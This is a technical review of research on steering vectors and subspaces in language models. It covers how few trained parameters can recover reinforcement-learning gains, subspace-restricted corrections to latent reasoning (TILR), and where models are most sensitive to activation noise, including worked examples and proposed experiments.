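The vectors match full training in every model except the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where they recover about 70 percent of the gain. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they contain 245,000 trained numbers, compared with the model's 14.7 billion weights.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through only 13 trained numbers. The model reached 91 percent on the math benchmark GSM8K. Thirteen numbers can't encode much new mathematics, so the ability must already be in the model, and training mostly makes the model use it.

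The table also compares the vectors with only one kind of training, a modest run of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B with trained vectors scored 74.7 percent on MATH-500, close to the 77.3 percent from training all its weights in the same way. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of that size scored 88.1 percent, so both results are well short of the best known for a model of that size.

### How much of the gain is one word?

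Qwen2.5-1.5B's untrained score of 0.3 percent can't be a fair measure of its mathematical ability. The reward requires an answer in a specified format, so much of the rise to 23.2 percent probably comes from learning that format.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, which is about three quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full training.

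The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the favoured opening was "Step". With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also affects all later tokens, where it isn't wanted.

Vectors at earlier layers affect more than the opening of an answer. A vector one layer before the last raised accuracy further in both models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it worked mainly through the final layer's MLP. It favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", as well as the symbols that begin a comment in Python. Sinii and colleagues suggest this may keep the model from ending its answer too soon.

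No vector trained at a single layer matched the vectors trained at all layers together when the models sampled their answers, though several did under greedy decoding. Full training evidently also makes the model more certain of its next token, and one vector can't increase that certainty enough. Greedy decoding hides the difference because it always picks the most likely token.

Vectors trained on one model sometimes improve a related model, but not reliably. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 percent of the gain it got from its own vectors. But the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model performed worse with vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B than with no steering.

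### Copying a trained model

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) first trained a whole model by reinforcement learning, then asked how much of its improvement a few vectors could reproduce in the original model.

The fully trained model is the teacher. The student is a frozen copy of the original model with one trainable vector added after each of layers 5 to 20. In one version, the student writes solutions and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. In another, the vectors are trained on solutions that the teacher wrote. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the vectors contain 40,960 trainable numbers in total.

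The researchers tested five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. For example, if the original model scored 50 percent and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 60, recovering 85 percent of the gain would mean a score of 58.5.

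### Where fixed vectors fail

Accuracy fell substantially, and in some settings collapsed, when the teacher was not a version of the student trained by reinforcement learning. The vectors did about as well as LoRA or training all the weights when the teacher was close to the student. When the teacher was more distant, training all the weights did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors.

A fixed vector makes the same change at every token, so it can only supply the part of the correction that all tokens have in common. In a simplified model of the problem, Cai and colleagues show that the best fixed vector is the average of the corrections needed at different tokens, and that it recovers this share of them:

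‖average correction‖² / (‖average correction‖² + average squared deviation from it)

Suppose half the tokens need the correction (1, 0.5) and half need (1, −0.5). The average is (1, 0) and the mean squared deviation from it is 0.25, so the best fixed vector recovers 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the corrections' mean squared length. If the tokens need (1, 2) and (1, −2) instead, it recovers only 20 percent. Doubling all the corrections changes neither percentage. By this account, a distant teacher is a problem only if imitating it requires different changes at different tokens, which is likely when the teacher is a different model that phrases its answers differently. These percentages describe the correction to activations, however, and recovering 80 percent of it need not produce 80 percent of the gain in accuracy.

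Morris and colleagues found that training on example solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same accuracy. But Cai's vectors could be trained on written solutions if the right teacher had written them, so imitation itself isn't the obstacle.

When Cai and colleagues steered a single layer, fixed vectors worked well in the early and middle layers but poorly in the last ones. LoRA still worked in the last layers, and the training signal for the vectors was as strong there as in the early layers.

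They think the number of remaining layers explains this. When a fixed shift is added at an early layer, the rest of the model can turn it into different effects at different tokens, but little processing remains after a vector added near the output. In support of this explanation, the vectors from about layer 26 onwards promoted "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". These words are useful at certain moments in a solution, but a fixed vector promotes them all the time.

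The remedy is to let the strength depend on the token:

h + σ(a·h) b

Here b is the shared direction, a is a second trained vector, and σ turns a·h into a strength between 0 and 1. If a detects that the model has just finished a doubtful step, the push towards "Wait" can be strong at that point and almost zero elsewhere. In the late layers, the learned strengths clustered near 0 (off) and 1 (fully on).

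Varying the strength of a single direction improved accuracy at all four late layers tested. A control with the same number of trained parameters but a constant strength did not, so the benefit came from varying the strength. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added directions, and with 16 it came close to the accuracy from training the whole layer.

### More than one direction works

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the trained directions are unique. After training one vector per layer, they trained more sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and used each set on its own. On science questions with the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the first set scored 67.5 percent and the eighth scored 62.0 percent. The eighth set clearly still works, though the 5.5-point loss is a larger share of the gain from steering than of the total score.

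Sinii and colleagues tried the same idea with less success. They trained alternatives at right angles to the original vector at layers 14 and 15, and neither worked as well. The two results may not conflict, since Cai's later sets were also worse than the first. Cai's vectors act at 16 layers together, which gives training more ways to work around the restriction. They are also trained to match a teacher that gives feedback on every token, while Sinii's are trained on one reward per solution.

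Cai and colleagues show that even when every token needs exactly the same correction, a vector at right angles to that correction can recover half the benefit if the later layers respond similarly to both directions. We therefore can't conclude that the improvement is eight-dimensional. The same situation arises with confidence and backtracking, and it makes any single direction a poor explanation of what the model is doing.

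The vectors are at least reproducible, since teachers trained in different ways led to similar directions for the same task. Training on one scientific subject also helped more with another when the two subjects' vectors were more similar, but this was tested on only six pairs of subjects, too few to establish a general rule.

### Trained vectors avoid high-variance directions

The trained vectors lie almost entirely outside the directions in which the original model's activations vary most. For each layer, Cai and colleagues computed the principal components of those activations and kept the top tenth, which would be 256 of 2,560 dimensions in the 4-billion-parameter model. Only 1 to 2 percent of the trained vectors' squared length fell within these components, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. This was true of the later orthogonal sets as well as the first.

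When the researchers then restricted the vectors to the top 30 percent of components during training, the vectors no longer recovered the gain. Only about 15 percent of their squared length lay in the top 10 percent of all components, whereas a random vector in the same restricted space would have about a third there. Training apparently kept the vectors away from the highest-variance directions even when there were fewer alternatives.

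Ordinary reinforcement learning on all the weights showed a similar pattern. While training went well, the difference between the trained and original models' activations stayed mostly outside the top tenth of directions by variance. When training was about to collapse, more of the difference fell inside the top tenth. Removing the part of the training signal that lay there kept training stable for 2,000 steps, while removing random, middle or low-variance parts did not. Large changes along high-variance directions therefore seem harmful, at least when the weights are changing too.

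Cai's finding is hard to reconcile with Manifold Steering, which reports better results after projecting its steering vector onto ten high-variance components. If it held for every steering vector, that projection would remove nearly everything useful.

### Why do the results conflict?

The methods may target different behaviours. Manifold Steering tries to reduce overthinking, and its two example sets differ in difficulty and in how far the solution has progressed. Both differences could cause large variation in activations. The improvement from reinforcement learning might instead depend on small adjustments that account for little of the overall variance.

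The layers also differ. Manifold Steering's best vectors came from the last layer, while Cai's measurements cover layers 5 to 20. The relationship between a direction's variance and its effect on the output could depend on the layer.

The most important difference is probably how each method estimates its vectors, because this alone can produce the conflict. In the earlier example, the score is 0.05a + 2b, where a has variance 100 and b has variance 1. Training follows the gradient of the score, (0.05, 2), so over 99.9 percent of a trained vector's squared length lies along b.

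Now compute a difference in means between activations with high and low scores. If a and b follow bell curves, this vector points along their covariances with the score:

(0.05 × 100, 2 × 1) = (5, 2)

It has 86 percent of its squared length along a. For the same model, layer and behaviour, one method yields a low-variance direction and the other a high-variance one. A difference in means shows how activations differ when the score is high, while a gradient shows which change in activations would raise the score.

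In this example, projecting onto high-variance directions would make steering much weaker. One unit of the trained vector raises the score by 2 and one unit of the difference in means raises it by 0.79, but after projection onto a, one unit raises it by only 0.05. Manifold Steering still changes behaviour after its projection, so the principal directions it uses can't be as weak as a.

Cai's result is also narrower than it first appears. Suppose half the tokens need the correction (3, 1) and half need (−3, 1), where the first coordinate has high variance. The best fixed vector is their average, (0, 1), which has no high-variance component even though most of each correction lies in that direction. Cai and colleagues make this point, and they note that a vector can work without having a low share in the principal subspace. High-variance directions might be useful to a method that adapts to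 each activation. Fang's logical subspace may be an example, since its directions lie within the components that hold 98 percent of the variance and its push depends on the activation. But this is weak evidence, because it may take many components to reach 98 percent, including some that each hold very little variance.

### An experiment that would decide

A good test would use one model and one definition of the principal subspace, and separately vary the layer, the estimation method and the behaviour, which could be either shorter solutions or higher accuracy.

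For shorter solutions, the difference-in-means vector would come from comparing long and short solutions to the same problems at matching points, and the trained vector would come from reinforcement learning with a reward for answers that are both correct and short. For accuracy, the difference-in-means vector would come from comparing a model's activations on identical text before and after reinforcement learning, and the trained vector would come from Cai's method. Making these four vectors at both a middle layer and the last layer gives eight in total.

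If the trained vectors lie outside the principal subspace and the differences in means lie inside it for both behaviours, the estimation method explains the conflict. If the vectors for shorter solutions lie inside the subspace and those for accuracy lie outside it under both methods, the behaviour explains the conflict. A pattern that reverses between the middle and last layers would suggest that depth explains it.

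The experiment should also split each vector into its parts inside and outside the principal subspace and steer with each part separately at several strengths, using random directions of the same length for comparison. Comparing only the parts' squared lengths could be misleading, because a small part of a vector can produce most of its effect.

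## Are subspace corrections more stable when questions are reworded or settings change?

Subspace corrections were more stable in the most direct test so far, although the subspace may not be the reason. *Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (Malarkkan, Roy Choudhury et al., 2026) restricted an existing method for correcting latent reasoning to a subspace. Models then answered reworded questions more consistently and were less sensitive to how the correction was tuned. But the new method, Trajectory-Invariant Latent Refinement (TILR), also limits the size of each correction, which could make models more stable whatever directions the corrections use.

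Of the four kinds of robustness set out at the start, the results support robustness to tuning most strongly and robustness to rewording less strongly. The experiments don't test robustness to random noise, or whether one subspace works on a new task or model.

### Correcting a model that writes nothing down

TILR works on Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A Coconut model reasons by feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input. Training starts with written chains of thought and replaces their steps with latent ones in stages. With six latent steps, GPT-2 solved 34.1 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 16.5 percent when it answered directly and 42.9 percent with a written chain of thought.

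Coconut has no separate mechanism for noticing and repairing a latent step that goes wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Post-Training Refinement of Latent Reasoning in Large Language Models*, add one without further training. They use two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, one stronger than the other. In the simplified form that Malarkkan and colleagues use, each latent step works as follows:

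1. Blend the previous state with the new one: b = α × previous + (1 − α) × new.
2. Run both checkpoints on b and subtract: d = strong output − weak output.
3. Add the correction: h = b + ηd.

Here α is the memory rate and η is the step size. Wang and colleagues write the correction as a gradient instead. Their printed formula appears to have the wrong sign, because it moves the state towards the weaker checkpoint when the two checkpoints' outputs are held fixed.

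The gains were small. On the MathQA benchmark, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 38.25 to 40.20 percent, and blending alone reached 40.02.

Malarkkan and colleagues identify three weaknesses. The first is that accuracy depends on tuning. Wang and colleagues used step sizes from 1 to 5,000 and found that accuracy depended mostly on the memory rate for MathQA, but more on the step size for another set of algebra problems. (Their formula averages over the activation's entries, so in GPT-2 a step size of 5,000 adds about 13 times d.) The second is that d may reflect quirks of the two checkpoints rather than better reasoning. The third is that d can point in any of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, including ones that change with a question's wording.

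### How TILR restricts the correction

TILR first needs a subspace:

1. Take 200 training questions, without their answers, and compute d at three latent steps for each. This gives 600 differences.
2. Find the main directions of these differences by singular value decomposition (SVD), which works like PCA but without first subtracting the average.
3. Keep enough directions to hold 90 percent of the differences' squared length.

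When the model answers a new question, TILR projects each correction d onto this subspace, giving Pd. It then computes an alignment score, γ = ‖Pd‖/‖d‖, and changes the state to

h = b + min(ηγ², 1) × Pd

Suppose η = 1, d has length 4 and the alignment is 0.5. The projection then has length 2, and multiplying it by the squared alignment, 0.25, gives a step of 0.5. The original method would move the state by 4. In general, when the cap of 1 isn't active, TILR's correction is γ³ times as long as the original. If the alignment is close to zero, the state stays almost where blending left it.

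Malarkkan and colleagues call the subspace invariant, meaning that the two checkpoints differ consistently within it. But SVD finds large differences, which need not be consistent. Suppose half the differences are (3, 1) and half are (−3, 1). The first coordinate holds exactly 90 percent of the squared length, so TILR would keep only that direction, where the difference changes sign. It would discard the second coordinate, where the difference is always 1.

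The calibration also uses one wording of each question and one pair of checkpoints. The calculation does not select for directions that stay the same when the wording or the checkpoints change, so their stability has to be tested experimentally.

### Results on reworded questions

For the main tests, Malarkkan and colleagues trained a separate 117-million-parameter GPT-2 for each benchmark. A Llama 3 model wrote five rewordings of each test question. The researchers measured how often the model's answers agreed across rewordings, and the average distance between its latent states. They call this distance "trajectory variance", although it is not a variance.

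The subspace correction raised answer agreement on all five benchmarks tested, by about 11.4 percent on average compared with the full-space correction. The table shows the fall in trajectory variance, the number of directions in each subspace, and the standard deviation of accuracy across six pairs of checkpoints.

| Benchmark | Directions kept, of 768 | Fall in trajectory variance | Spread across checkpoints, full space | Spread across checkpoints, TILR |
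|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 171 | 49.5% | 0.160 points | 0.044 points |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 156 | 38.5% | 0.350 points | 0.165 points |
| PrOntoQA | 84 | 15.8% | 0.605 points | 0.216 points |
| ProsQA (logic puzzles that require search) | 66 | 4.8% | 0.525 points | 0.210 points |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 38 | 38.9% | – | – |

Results on the five benchmarks don't support the idea that corrections with fewer dimensions are more robust. GSM8K has the largest subspace and the largest fall in trajectory variance, while ProsQA has a much smaller subspace and hardly improves. However, five benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways.

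The 171 directions make up 22 percent of the residual stream's dimensions, which is not especially few. The ten largest held 76 to 84 percent of the squared length, and the rest was spread thinly over many more directions. *Invariant Reasoning Directions in Latent Trajectories of Language Models*, another version of the paper, uses the term "low-rank", which suits those ten directions better than the whole subspace.

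The subspace also overlaps with the directions in which activations vary from question to question. The overlap was 0.34 for SVAMP and about 0.8 for GSM8K and GSM-Plus, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. A change of wording could therefore still shift the correction within the subspace, and projection would not remove that shift.

Neither stability measure shows whether the model's answers are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer to all five rewordings has perfect agreement, and even with TILR, GPT-2 gets 72 percent of GSM8K problems wrong. Malarkkan and colleagues warn that their method may make errors more repeatable. Trajectory variance would also fall if the correction pulled the states for all questions together, including unrelated ones. Dividing the variance by the distance between the states for unrelated questions would rule that out.

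### Checkpoints and settings

The spread between checkpoint pairs fell by 53 to 73 percent across the four benchmarks tested. The largest relative fall was on GSM8K, from 0.160 to 0.044 percentage points. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so the spread fell from roughly two problems to less than one, and the choice of checkpoints hardly mattered to begin with. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA the choice mattered somewhat more, but still by only about half a point.

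A shared subspace doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On PrOntoQA, the subspaces from different checkpoint pairs had an average overlap of only 0.37, and the spread fell by 64 percent. On GSM-Plus, the subspaces were almost identical, with an overlap of 0.99, but the spread fell by 53 percent. If TILR worked by finding directions common to all pairs, the spread should probably have fallen more on GSM-Plus than on PrOntoQA.

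The results for tuning are more impressive. Malarkkan and colleagues tried a range of settings around the best one and recorded the highest and lowest accuracy:

| Benchmark | Full space, best | Full space, worst | TILR, best | TILR, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4% | 21.9% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| GSM-Plus | 13.6% | 9.5% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| SVAMP | 31.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 33.1% |

GPT-2 scored 26.6 percent on GSM8K and 30.0 percent on SVAMP without any correction. A badly tuned full-space correction lowered its scores, but TILR kept them above both baselines at every setting tried.

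Some of this may follow directly from the cap on the step size, because increasing η has no effect once ηγ² exceeds 1. How much the cap contributes is unclear. The paper's text says the researchers varied both α and η, but the table's caption describes the settings as "non-step". If only α varied, the cap is a less obvious explanation.

Malarkkan and colleagues also chose TILR's settings on GSM8K and used them unchanged on the other benchmarks. This is further evidence that TILR is robust to tuning, but not that its subspace transfers between benchmarks, because each benchmark had its own model, checkpoints and calibration.

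### Small gains from a weak starting point

With GPT-2, TILR beat the full-space correction on all six accuracy benchmarks by 0.2 to 2.2 points, but only the gain on ProsQA, from 88.5 to 90.4 percent, was clearly larger than the reported errors. On GSM8K, for example, the gain was 0.95 points and the standard errors were above 1. The gains were clearer with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 2.4 to 3.3 points on three benchmarks, with standard errors of 0.7 or less. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the gains were 1.0 to 2.3 points.

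The GPT-2 models also started from a low level. Even with TILR's corrections, they scored 27.7 percent on GSM8K and 90.4 percent on ProsQA, below the 34.1 and 97.0 percent that Hao and colleagues reported for uncorrected Coconut on the same base model. The gains might shrink on a better-trained Coconut model, since corrections may help less when training has left less to fix.

### Could a smaller step explain the stability?

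When two rewordings put the model in states b₁ and b₂, the corrected states differ by

(b₁ − b₂) + η(d₁ − d₂)

If the two corrections push the states apart, reducing η brings the states closer together, whatever the corrections' directions. TILR shortens corrections by projecting them, multiplying them by γ², and capping the step at 1.

The first two should have only a modest effect on a typical question. The subspace holds about 90 percent of the squared length of the calibration differences, so γ² is around 0.9 and γ³ around 0.85. This makes the correction about 15 percent shorter, and somewhat shorter still on new questions that fit the subspace less well. That alone would be unlikely to halve trajectory variance on GSM8K.

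The cap may matter more. Removing it changed GSM8K accuracy from 27.7 to 27.2 percent, which is well within error, but any change suggests that the cap had been active on some steps. Since γ can't exceed 1, η would then have to be above 1, and at such a setting the full-space method adds more than the entire difference between the two checkpoints.

Malarkkan and colleagues ran several controls on GSM8K. The standard errors are between 1.0 and 1.4 points.

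| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, blending only | 25.6% |
| Full space | 26.9% |
| Full space, step scaled by alignment | 27.4% |
| Projected, step not scaled | 27.6% |
| TILR | 27.7% |
| Only the directions TILR discards | 26.7% |
| Directions of greatest variance in the inputs | 23.4% |
| Random subspace | 23.1% |

The last two rows use 171 directions each and do worse than no correction, so the choice of directions affects accuracy. But scaling the step while keeping every direction works about as well as TILR. Using the discarded directions, which should be the unstable and harmful ones, scores only 1 point less than TILR. A similar knockout control did worse than TILR on five of the six benchmarks.

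These controls all measure accuracy, but the objection is about stability. A random subspace could reduce accuracy and still make the model more stable. The most relevant evidence comes from the two larger models, because their results include the uncorrected backbone. Each cell below gives the values without correction, with the full-space correction, and with TILR.

| Model and benchmark | Trajectory variance | Answer agreement |
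|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.26, 0.26, 0.21 | 0.61, 0.64, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SVAMP | 0.33, 0.31, 0.30 | 0.51, 0.55, 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM-Plus | 0.34, 0.33, 0.24 | 0.58, 0.55, 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 0.29, 0.28, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SVAMP | 0.28, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM-Plus | 0.22, 0.22, 0.19 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.55 |

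TILR is steadier than the uncorrected model in all six rows. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, that TILR's only advantage is a smaller step. If that were true, its results should lie between those of the full-space correction and no correction.

It doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, shrinking the correction to zero leaves the blended state, not plain Coconut, and blending could itself make trajectories steadier. Second, a medium step can beat both extremes. Suppose two rewordings put the state at −1 and 1, and the correction moves each towards 0 by η times its distance from 0. The states are 2 apart at η = 0, coincide at η = 1, and overshoot to be 2 apart again at η = 2. A full-space correction of the right length might therefore do as well as TILR.

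For the models in the same table, the full-space correction never increased trajectory variance, and it lowered answer agreement in only one row. This casts some doubt on TILR's premise that full-space correction makes reasoning diverge across rewordings. In most cases, TILR improved on a correction that was already harmless or slightly helpful.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by running the full-space correction, TILR and random subspaces at several step sizes, all with the same blending, and comparing answer agreement for corrections of equal length. If TILR still had higher agreement than the others, the choice of directions would explain its advantage.

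### Do the latent states matter to the answer?

Latent states can also be steady because the model hardly uses them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) swapped latent states between MMLU questions. In a Coconut version of Llama 3 8B, accuracy went from 60.9 to 61.0 percent. Swapping written chains of thought between questions cut accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. Making such a model's latent states steadier would achieve very little.

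In smaller models, the effect of removing the latent steps depends on the task. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that removing them from GPT-2 Coconut models cut accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on GSM8K, but only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent on ProsQA. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) also found a drop of at most 1 point on ProsQA in four models of 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 model, the final answer was already the leading candidate at the first latent step, so the model had probably computed it while processing the question.

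In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent step at a time to zero. In several models, this changed 10 to 20 percent or more of answers on GSM8K, but mostly under 10 percent on a commonsense benchmark. Steadier latent states should therefore help most in arithmetic, where TILR also reduced trajectory variance the most.

It is therefore odd that TILR's clearest accuracy gain with GPT-2 was on ProsQA. However, a model that doesn't need its latent states can still change its answers when those states are altered strongly enough. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, strongly amplifying certain directions changed Coconut's answers on ProsQA, even though removing those directions did not. Malarkkan and colleagues' model may also rely on its latent states more than the others do, since it scored about 9 points lower on ProsQA before any correction.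 Removing its latent steps would test this.

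## Where are models most sensitive to noise?

Models seem to be most sensitive to noise inside the subspace that carries the current task. Noise aimed at that subspace does far more damage than noise of the same size elsewhere. Random noise seldom does that much damage because little of it falls inside a small subspace. Rewording a question also moves activations less inside the subspace than outside it. The best evidence for this comes from tasks with one-word answers, and nobody has yet repeated the test on long chains of reasoning.

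### How much random noise reaches a small subspace

In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a 70-dimensional subspace contains about 1.7 percent (70/4,096) of the squared length of random noise. If the noise is as long as the activation, the part inside the subspace is about 13 percent as long (the square root of 0.017).

At the same total length, noise confined to the subspace disturbs it 7.6 times as strongly as random noise does. Experiments that match the two kinds of noise by total length therefore compare very different disturbances to the task.

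The protection also depends on the subspace being small relative to the model's full space. TILR's much larger subspace for GSM8K would contain 22 percent of the noise's squared length, so the noise inside it would be 47 percent as long as the full noise vector.

### Noise aimed at the task

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added noise to a task subspace in Llama-3-8B. They studied in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained 12 examples of one relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by one for the model to complete. The 34 relations came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements.

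To find the subspace, they took the last token's activation at layer 30 of 32. They represented each correct answer by the unembedding vector of its first token and looked for the directions along which activations and answers vary together. They needed 68 to 73 directions to keep 98 percent of this shared variation.

They then patched activations from prompts with correct examples into runs where the examples were corrupted, for instance by shuffling their answers:

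| Part replaced | Dimensions | Accuracy | Lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | – |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Task subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |

With correct examples, the model scored 66.0 percent. Similarly, in Qwen2.5-7B, patching a 45-dimensional subspace restored 83.7 percent of the lost accuracy, and patching the complement lowered accuracy.

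The choice of directions matters too. In a related test, the researchers tried to make the model answer with a different relation, such as a country's language when the prompt asked for its capital. Patching the task subspace worked in 58.8 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent for a random subspace of the same dimension and 3.3 percent for a subspace from an unrelated task. The last two rates were about the same as with no patch.

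The complement also contains some useful information, though. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues measured how 12 examples change an activation, then added only the complement's share of that change to a run without examples. Accuracy reached 58 percent, compared with about 66 percent for the task subspace's share and 75 percent for the model with its examples. This is hard to reconcile with a restoration of exactly zero, so it is safer to conclude that the task subspace holds most of what patching can recover.

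The noise test used questions that the model had answered correctly and added noise of equal length to the task subspace, its complement or all dimensions. Small amounts had little effect in any of these cases. When the noise was about twice as long as the activation, accuracy fell to the low 20s for noise in the task subspace but stayed at roughly two thirds for the other two kinds. Only the largest noise ruined accuracy in all three cases.

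Confining the noise to a few dimensions does not by itself explain the damage. Picking a random 73-dimensional subspace and then a random vector inside it is equivalent to picking a random vector from the full space. The full-space condition therefore also serves as a random-subspace control, and it did much less harm.

Full-space noise of that size also has a component in the task subspace about 0.27 times as long as the activation. This noise did no more visible harm than noise that avoided the subspace, so the model can evidently tolerate a moderate disturbance there.

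It is harder to tell whether the sensitive directions represent the task or just the answer. The researchers chose directions that vary with the answers' unembedding vectors, in a layer very close to the output. Noise there may just scramble the candidate answers' scores, with almost no layers left to correct them. Adding noise to the subspace from an unrelated task would be a useful control, as would repeating the test in a middle layer.

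Recalling a capital is also a long way from solving a competition problem, where the directions that matter may change from step to step.

### What the stability bound assumes

Tang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a disturbance outside the task subspace can change a prediction. Leaving out a small logarithmic term, it is

change in prediction ≤ constant × ‖v‖ × R × √(r/M)

Here v is the disturbance, R measures the total variation in the irrelevant directions, r is the dimension of the task subspace, and M is the number of examples. Disturbances outside the task subspace matter less as the learner sees more examples, and matter more when that subspace has more dimensions.

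A small example shows why. Suppose the right answer is always 3z, and each input also contains an irrelevant number t. In a handful of examples, z and t will be slightly correlated by chance, so the model might learn 3z + 0.1t. Changing t by 1 then moves the prediction by 0.1. With more examples, the chance correlation shrinks, and so does the weight on t.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- the answer is a linear function of the input and depends only on the part inside the subspace;
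- the inputs follow a bell curve, and their relevant and irrelevant parts are independent (a second version allows a weak correlation and adds a term for it);
- the examples contain no errors;
- the learner uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights;
- the number of examples exceeds some multiple of r.

The bound applies to ridge regression and covers changes to an input, whereas the experiment adds noise to an activation in a language model. The last assumption also looks doubtful here, because if we take r to be the measured dimension of about 70, prompts with 12 examples probably fall outside the range that the theorem covers.

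The bound does not cover noise inside the subspace. In the small case, changing z by 1 changes the prediction by 3, regardless of the number of examples. Some sensitivity is unavoidable because the prediction must depend on z for the model to do the task.

### Activation plateaus

Small noise did little harm in any part of Llama-3-8B's activation, which fits a more general pattern. If we gradually move an activation towards one from a different prompt, the model's output barely changes at first, then shifts over a short distance. Researchers call this first stretch an activation plateau.

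*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) maps these plateaus by blending activations after the first layer. Models with random weights don't have them. The boundaries between plateaus become sharper with more training and in larger models. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crosses a single boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates switch along the way.

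Moving an activation changes the output sooner in some directions than in others. In GPT-2, *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared small changes along random directions with changes along the difference between two real activations. From layer 3 onwards, the output was more sensitive to the real differences, even when the random directions had the same covariance as real activations.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes the plateaus as basins: later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards a region that produces coherent text. In this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. When the researchers adjusted the steering strength for each activation so that it reached the other basin, the model became much more likely to switch to the target language than with a fixed strength.

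This means weak steering may have almost no effect, while slightly stronger steering may have a large one. It could also help explain why some perturbed steering vectors work as well as the originals.

### A test of error correction

There is a theoretical reason to expect a plateau to let meaningful changes through rather than protect a model equally against every disturbance. Models may represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature produces small false signals along the others. To compute reliably, a model would have to suppress these false signals while still responding to real features.

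Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested for this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They disturb an activation a by rotating it through an angle α:

new a = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d

The direction d has length 1 and is at right angles to a, so the rotation leaves the activation's length unchanged. This separates the effect of direction from the effect of size. The test has four steps:

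1. Rotate the last token's activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction.
2. Measure how far this moves the activation at the second-to-last layer.
3. Find the smallest angle at which the movement passes a threshold, which marks the edge of the plateau.
4. Do the same for a second direction, and for mixtures of the two.

At the edge of the plateau for a mixture, let x be the push along the first direction, divided by the push that this direction needs on its own. Let y be the same for the second direction. The exponent p is the number that best fits

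xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters, not how it is split between the two directions. If p is larger, a push split evenly between them must be bigger than a push along either one alone to have the same effect. It must be about 5 percent bigger at p = 2.3, and at most 41 percent bigger however large p is.

| Kind of direction | Median p |
|---|---|
| Difference in means for a concept | 2.30 |
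| Top sparse-autoencoder features | 2.19 |
| Directions trained to have a large effect downstream | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 1.97 |

The concepts included gender, wealth, and natural and programming languages. As the researchers turned the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2.

The gap between 2.3 and 2 matters because an exponent p above 2 allows the response to a disturbance to favour each feature over mixtures of features, even when there are more features than residual-stream dimensions. Error correction in superposition requires this. When p = 2, the response is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent favoured directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so it can't favour every feature.

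A difference of 5 percent is small for a pair of directions. The true figure may be higher, because the measured directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

The difference also grows when a disturbance mixes more directions. By the same formula, at p = 2.3, a push spread evenly over 4,096 equally sensitive directions would need to be about 1.7 times as large as a push along one of them to have the same effect. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the pairs tested, but it suggests why random noise might do less harm than a push of equal size along one meaningful direction.

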